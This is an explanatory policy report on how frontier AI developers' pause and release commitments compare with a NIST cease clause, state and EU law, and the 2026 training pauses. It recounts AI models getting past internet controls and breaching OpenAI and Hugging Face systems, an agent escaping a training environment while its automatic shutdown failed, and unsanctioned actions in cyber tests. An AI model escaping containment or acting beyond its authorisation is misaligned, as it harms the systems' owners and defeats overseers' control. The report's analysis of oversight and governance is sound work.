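Under its *Preparedness Framework*, **OpenAI** does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee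 oversees the decisions.

This framework dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it, but OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement as of early December. In the meantime, it has described stricter practices in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, which proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind aviation and nuclear companies use, but OpenAI treats that as a goal to work toward.

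OpenAI also has a much faster rule for work already under way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that if monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas most launch rules require someone to prove the danger first. This rule covers a single activity and does not settle whether OpenAI should train the model at all.

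**Google DeepMind** sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risk without further mitigation. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, was still the latest version listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page in July. The framework's clearest stop applies to release. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, no model can go into broad deployment until an internal governance body has reviewed and approved a documented safety case. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall, but finds that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

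**Meta** used to make the plainest promise to pause. In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta wrote "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. On April 8, 2026, it published a renamed version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it described as more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). In the corresponding sentence of the new version, Meta promises to "implement the measures outlined in Table 1". Those measures can still include a halt, but the sentence no longer promises one.

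Meta also made the trigger stricter. The old thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic threat, so a model that gave a terrorist excellent advice might have fallen below them if the same advice was available elsewhere. The new thresholds depend on whether the model would "substantially contribute", so more models could reach them.

### The policies beside the NIST clause

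The table compares the cease clause with the halting provisions described above. Its NIST entries also draw on the numbered outcomes about who is responsible.

| | NIST | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Unacceptable negative risk | Highly capable model, plus either a clear lead or rivals with strong safeguards | High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | Critical capability level without an approved safety case | Critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate |
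| **Scope** | Development and deployment | Development and deployment | Deployment at High; also development at Critical | Broad deployment | Measures listed in the framework |
| **Decision-maker** | The organization, with executives responsible | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and trust | Company leadership, with advice and board oversight | Internal governance body | Meta |
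| **Evidence required** | None specified | Strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or safeguards that match rivals' | Showing that safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | Documented safety case | Assessment of the model's contribution to specified threats |
| **Condition for resuming** | Organization can sufficiently manage the risk | Evidence above, or loss of the lead | Risk sufficiently minimized | Approval of the safety case | Implied: successful mitigation |
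| **Publicity** | None required | Risk report every three to six months, with some redactions | Published framework | Published framework | Published framework and a safety report on its Muse Spark model |
| **Enforcement** | None by NIST | Internal reporting, and an outside check of procedures about once a year | Board committee | Internal governance | Internal governance |

Anthropic's condition for resuming differs most from NIST's. If Anthropic delays a model because it is ahead of its rivals, it can end the delay when it no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if the model is as dangerous as before. Under NIST's cease clause, a rival's progress is not a reason to restart, because it does not make the risk more manageable.

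NIST's clause is also much broader, covering any AI system and any severe harm. It would apply to the benefits agency's fraud model if the model were cutting off honest people's income, but none of the four developers' pause commitments would. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and says it handles other harms through other policies. If a chatbot encouraged hundreds of users to harm themselves, NIST's clause would clearly apply, but probably no developer's promise to pause would.

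The developers are more specific than NIST about the dangers they cover. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons describes a well-funded team that could use a model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. An evaluator can design tests around that description, but NIST's phrase "catastrophic risks are present" doesn't specify anything to measure.

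But specific thresholds can be too narrow and difficult to define. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledged that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". A developer could combine the two approaches by setting precise thresholds for the dangers it can foresee and keeping the NIST clause for everything else.

### The argument against pausing alone

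Anthropic's case for dropping its unilateral promise can be set out in five steps:

1. What matters to society is the total risk from all developers, not the risk from any one of them.
2. If one developer pauses, its rivals will continue and soon build equally capable models.
3. Some of those rivals will have weaker safeguards, and they will then set the pace.
4. The developer that paused will lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence the industry.
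5. A lone pause may therefore leave the world less safe, so a developer should not promise one unless its rivals do the same.

Whether a pause would increase total risk depends on how much the careful developer improves its rivals' behavior. Suppose its model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and three rivals' models have a 2% chance each, all independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 6.8%. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, that chance falls to 5.9%. The pause would increase total risk only if each rival's risk rose from 2% to more than 2.33%, an increase of about a sixth. Such an increase is possible, but arguing for it requires evidence beyond the fact that rivals will continue.

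Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offers some evidence of such influence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices spread to others. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This mechanism is plausible, but Amodei has a stake in the account being true.

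It also weakens the argument, because if rivals copy a company's good practices, they might copy a well-explained pause, or at least come under pressure from their own staff to do so. Amodei would probably answer that companies have the most influence at the front of the field, and that a company that stops soon falls behind. That is a better objection to long pauses than to short ones. A developer with a six-month lead could stop for two months to repair its security and still be four months ahead, if its rivals kept to their previous pace.

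Every developer can also use the same argument. If each of four companies would stop only when the other three do, all four will continue even if they would all prefer to stop. Anthropic's conditional promises are meant to avoid this, since a company that promises in advance to match careful rivals gives them a reason to be careful. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold, and such promises don't help much if nobody can see what the rivals are doing.

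A more basic objection is that a company is responsible for the danger its own product adds, whatever other companies sell. A drug maker could not defend selling an untested medicine by saying that a competitor sells one too. In medicine, though, a regulator can also stop the competitor, so a company can be careful without risking its survival. The comparison therefore supports regulating every AI developer more strongly than it supports expecting one to stop alone.

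Both Anthropic and OpenAI now draw roughly that conclusion. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but he attaches no threshold or test to this promise. He also proposes legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

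On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence (in the technical sense, not the federal one) becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI argues the rules must be shared so that cautious companies are not left behind. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The proposal has the form of a conditional pause commitment, but most of its terms are not yet specified. Constantin notes that it does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or say what happens to a company that breaks the rules.

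### Clauses that relax safeguards when rivals go ahead

OpenAI's current framework lets it adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This provision drew particular attention when the framework came out, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

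Anthropic permits something similar through what it calls marginal risk analysis, an argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If it relies partly on this argument while risk across the industry is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, state the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. Google DeepMind notes that its security measures have their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them too. This could become a reason to relax the measures, but it does not by itself permit the company to do so.

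There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a particular poison, a second company protects few people by refusing to discuss it, and its filters may block chemists with legitimate questions. Safeguards can also put a company at a real disadvantage against one that spends nothing on them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

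Small adjustments add up. If companies take turns making changes that each increase total risk by 5%, and each company judges its change too small to be meaningful, total risk after 20 changes is about 2.7 times what it was. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival slows this process but doesn't prevent it, because the rival may relax its own safeguards next. A fixed upper limit on total risk would prevent it, but no company can enforce one on the others.

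The clauses also give a company a commercial incentive to conclude that its rival's safeguards are poor, even though it usually knows less about them than about its own. Requiring an outside reviewer to confirm the comparison would help. Anthropic requires outside review of a risk report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves.

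A company whose policy has no exception for competition might rewrite the policy when a rival moves ahead, as Anthropic did in February 2026. An exception that sets conditions in advance and requires a public explanation is better than such a rewrite. NIST's clause has no exception for competition, although an organization can reach the same result by quietly raising its risk tolerance.

### Whether any law makes the promises enforceable

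Most recent agreements between developers and governments are voluntary. In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

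California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, goes further. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promised in its framework to pause and then didn't would therefore break the law.

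However, SB 53 does not require the framework to contain such a promise. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A $1 million penalty is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing, although a public finding that it broke its own safety rules could hurt it more by damaging its reputation.

Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the documents they write to comply with the law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says may go beyond legal requirements and define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise calls the RSP voluntary and addresses SB 53 in separate compliance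 documents. A promise to pause that appears only in the voluntary document is probably not enforceable as part of the framework that SB 53 requires. The company could still be liable for a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, but that would be harder to prove than a failure to follow a written rule.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a binding counterpart to part of the cease clause. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act in December 2025, and the amended law appears to rely on published frameworks and incident reports instead. It allows higher penalties than California's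 law, up to $3 million for repeated violations.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a duty to stop. Its safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. A company that signs it agrees to proceed with developing, selling or using such a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first take measures to make them acceptable, which may include withholding or recalling the model. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on this chapter, gives developers sample language for assessing risks and deciding whether to accept them.

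Signing the code is voluntary, and each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Unlike NIST's clause, though, the code is one way to show compliance with a binding law. The AI Act requires developers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks whether or not they sign. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that violates these duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

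Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the act, but it has to persuade the Commission of its compliance by other means, and it has not accepted the code's rule against proceeding while risks are unacceptable. The Commission can question whether the signatories' criteria for acceptable risk are adequate. A signatory that justified a dangerous model by pointing to its competitors would have to convince the regulator as well as its own board.

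## Pauses and withheld releases at frontier developers in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some model training and held a model back from general release. Both cited incidents and test results, not legal orders. Readers can compare these decisions with the companies' earlier promises and with the NIST cease clause, under which work stops until the organization can sufficiently manage the risks.

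### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software, but it did not release the model publicly. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

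A limited release is an option between go and no-go. It suits an ability that helps both attackers and defenders, because the developer can give defenders access first. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. If that estimate is right, defenders had perhaps seven months before other developers' models were likely to catch up. Anthropic offered a similar model to everyone after about two months.

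Anthropic added safeguards for the June release but did not remove the dangerous ability. Whether it managed the risk well enough therefore depends on how reliably those safeguards detect dangerous requests.

Restricting who can use a model also does little to stop it from misbehaving when no one is misusing it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

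### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

OpenAI's first halt of the summer affected only its own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on what it had learned.

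A more serious failure also happened that month, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI. The company's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, and they broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had slowed its work. It gave two reasons: the breach, and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. The slowdown had several parts:

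- Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could resume.
- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.
- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and set no date for starting it.
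- Many jobs involving Astra stayed paused until staff had moved them to more secure environments. Safety and alignment work moved first.

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather the evidence OpenAI wanted before starting the largest run. This is close to the sensible reading of the cease clause, under which work that reduces the risk can continue.

The two-week training pause covered models meant for release. But the model mainly responsible for the breach was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The job-by-job halt was therefore the more relevant response to the breach, although the training pause got more attention.

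OpenAI said individual jobs could resume once they met the new security requirements, which staff can check. For the largest run, it wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment", but didn't say how much evidence would be enough. The announcement also doesn't identify who ordered the pause. NIST's GOVERN 2.3 makes executives responsible for such decisions, but outsiders can't easily hold anyone responsible without a name.

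OpenAI publicly launched GPT-6 Astra within five weeks of determining, on August 7, that the model might have critical cyber capability. On September 11, Siddiqui (2026) referred to the launch in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The Preparedness Framework allows a release when safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, so the launch depended on OpenAI's own judgment that its safeguards met this standard.

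### OpenAI's pause from September 20 to October 1

On September 20, an agent in a restricted training environment contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the automatic shutdown then failed. Staff ended the run manually about two and a half hours later.

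In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert had that priority, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed. Knight Capital's staff overlooked their warnings in 2012, whereas somebody at OpenAI saw the alert almost at once, but the run still continued. MANAGE 2.4 calls for a working mechanism and people who understand that they are responsible for using it. At OpenAI, the mechanism failed, and the person who acknowledged the alert either lacked the authority to stop the run or did not use it quickly.

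OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the public API kept working, according to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026). Keeping them available was reasonable because the incident involved an unreleased model. The stop was also much easier than switching off a hospital's triage software, because no customer depended on the training runs.

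OpenAI said it would resume after validating its fixes and completing more adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. It planned to abandon the affected run and start a new one with additional alignment measures, even though the training reward already penalized this kind of escape. Abandoning the run makes sense because repairing the environment would not change what the model had already learned.

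The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. On October 23, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

OpenAI has since introduced a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order from a person or an automatic system. It works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function, and output also stops if the control becomes unavailable. This corrects a weakness, but the 35 seconds do not include the time before the order is given, which made up most of the delay on September 20.

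### A withheld OpenAI model and a pause at Anthropic

During the September pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

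The two questions in MANAGE 1.1 had different answers in this case. Persistence was presumably one of the model's purposes, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at it, but OpenAI still decided that deployment should not proceed. OpenAI also acted on its researchers' concerns, whereas in April 2025 it had released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite testers' doubts. But without a published definition of the bar, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether a later version passed the same test.

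At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in a test by the UK institute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company found the model kept believing it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and alerts a person. It had also been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

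北京商报 describes the pause as a suspension of nonessential training, with some training environments frozen as they were. The headlines suggested a broader pause.

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's pause may already have been under way at the time, since it followed incidents from July.

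### OpenAI's safety cases and release reviews

OpenAI responded to the summer's incidents by changing how it decides whether a model may proceed. Under its guidelines of September 28, it wants safety documentation before a frontier training run continues, covering technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. It is also working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules.

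OpenAI wants the documents to develop into safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deploying a system in a given context, which assumes that the system is finished and its use is known. Neither is true during a training run, because the model keeps changing and may gain an ability it did not have when the company approved the run. A safety case for training would therefore need to specify which test results during the run would invalidate it.

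The November document adds reviews between three stages of a model's life:

| Stage | Who uses the model | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Safety documentation, under the September guidelines |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for ordinary work | A safety review, with tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it |
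| External deployment | Customers and the public | A further safety review, with more evaluations and, for the most capable models, tests by outsiders |

The review before internal deployment fills a gap in many launch processes, which concentrate on release to customers. Once deployed internally, a model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls internal deployment a large change in risk. It had learned in July, from its long-running model, that staff can run into failures that earlier tests miss.

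Reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI says it may halt training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short of its standards. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage but does not have to, so a team could pass a review that the group never examines. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions. OpenAI reserves outside testing for the last stage, so it largely judges for itself whether a model is safe enough for its own staff to use.

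OpenAI uses limited release as well. Vetted security specialists and life scientists can get access to stronger capabilities through programs called Daybreak and Rosalind.

### Whether earlier promises required the halts

Most of these decisions went beyond what the companies had clearly promised.

| Decision | Required by an earlier promise? | Basis for going ahead afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April | Apparently not | Safeguards on a similar model |
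| OpenAI pauses access to its long-running model, July | Apparently not | New tests and better alignment |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | Only if Astra had reached the Critical threshold | Stronger security and monitoring |
| OpenAI stops one training run, September 20 | Probably, under its August rule on alerts | None, since OpenAI abandoned the run |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September | Apparently not | Validated fixes and further adversarial testing |
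| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Unclear | Meeting a bar that OpenAI did not define |
| Anthropic pauses some training, summer | Apparently not | New monitoring and tighter access |

The August pause is the hardest to classify as required or voluntary. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had found only that Astra "may" be Critical, and it described the pause as taking the time to meet its own standards, which makes it sound voluntary. But a framework that applies only after a company is certain would be of little use, so the threshold probably made the choice easier.

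Anthropic's promises to delay apply to models that can automate AI research. They do not appear to have required either of its decisions, although under its policy the company may pause even when no specific commitment applies.

OpenAI also did not attribute its August pause to NIST. Its announcement gave the breach and the company's own threshold as the reasons, although its May 2026 governance framework says that emerging national and international risk-management standards inform its approach.

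Discretion worked reasonably well here, since the companies stopped when their promises did not require it, but they could also have continued. In each case, others had a reason to want the company to continue, because both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at valuations of about a trillion dollars each. OpenAI acknowledged that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

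OpenAI probably had not sufficiently managed the risks when it ended the August pause. An agent escaped from a training environment again on September 20, 33 days after the announcement. However, NIST does not ask for zero risk, and OpenAI considered this incident less severe than the earlier ones. Its monitoring also detected the agent within minutes. The failed shutdown is harder to excuse because OpenAI could have tested the shutdown process with a drill.

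The September conditions come closer to NIST's standard, because OpenAI promised to test its fixes before resuming training instead of relying on a plan to make them. It did not publish what results would count as passing. It also said at the time that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which makes the decision depend on the company's own confidence. Outside reviewers could have checked whether that confidence was justified. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published separate reports on the July breach, but investigating what had gone wrong did not give either group the power to approve a restart.

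### The dispute over what should follow

On July 28, before either company had announced a training pause, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. The signatories included Amodei and two of Anthropic's other founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter within hours.

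The breach and the evidence about Astra are enough to explain why OpenAI paused. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses that followed it, and it may have made them easier to announce. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. His criticism fits the table, where most halts depended on what a company's leaders decided that week.

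In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. He then backed Amodei's public call for a slowdown. TechSpot reports that this support helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. An agreement among competitors to slow down may protect the public, but it may also restrict competition, and a court cannot rely only on the companies' own account of which it does. This is a practical reason for a government to set the pace of AI development.

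On August 7, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* on a new process between the White House and AI companies that could influence how the companies develop and use advanced AI. Many details remain confidential. Secrecy about a model's weaknesses may be justified, because describing them could help an attacker, but secrecy about the rules themselves is much harder to justify. Without knowing the rules, the public can't tell whether officials can stop a dangerous training run or only ask about it, or whether they influenced any of the year's pauses.

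Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to control them in tests. Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

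"Many" is imprecise, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But Axios reported that Altman himself had said in August that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Keeping such models inside the company would be a weak remedy, as Anthropic argued in its reply to the November report. OpenAI's experience supports this, since the July breach involved a model never meant for customers. The cease clause covers development for the same reason. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

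In his November essay, Amodei proposed legal requirements for frontier developers. They would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside their companies, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, at least four times as long as either of OpenAI's training pauses. Amodei opposes a general pause, so his proposal would disappoint the employees who think training should stop now, unless the government used its power to block training.

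The power to block would let someone other than the developer decide that a risk is unacceptable, which the cease clause does not do. Its value would depend on the legal test. Officials who had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent would often act too late, since a training run can create the danger long before anyone gets hurt. But if a vague suspicion were enough, they could stop useful work or punish a company for political reasons.

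David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The suspicion is reasonable when a leading company proposes rules for its own market. Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up can, and rules that slow everyone could help it keep its lead. However, the waiting period would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and the government could use its blocking power against Anthropic too. Limiting the duties to very large developers, as California does, would remove much of the burden on smaller competitors.
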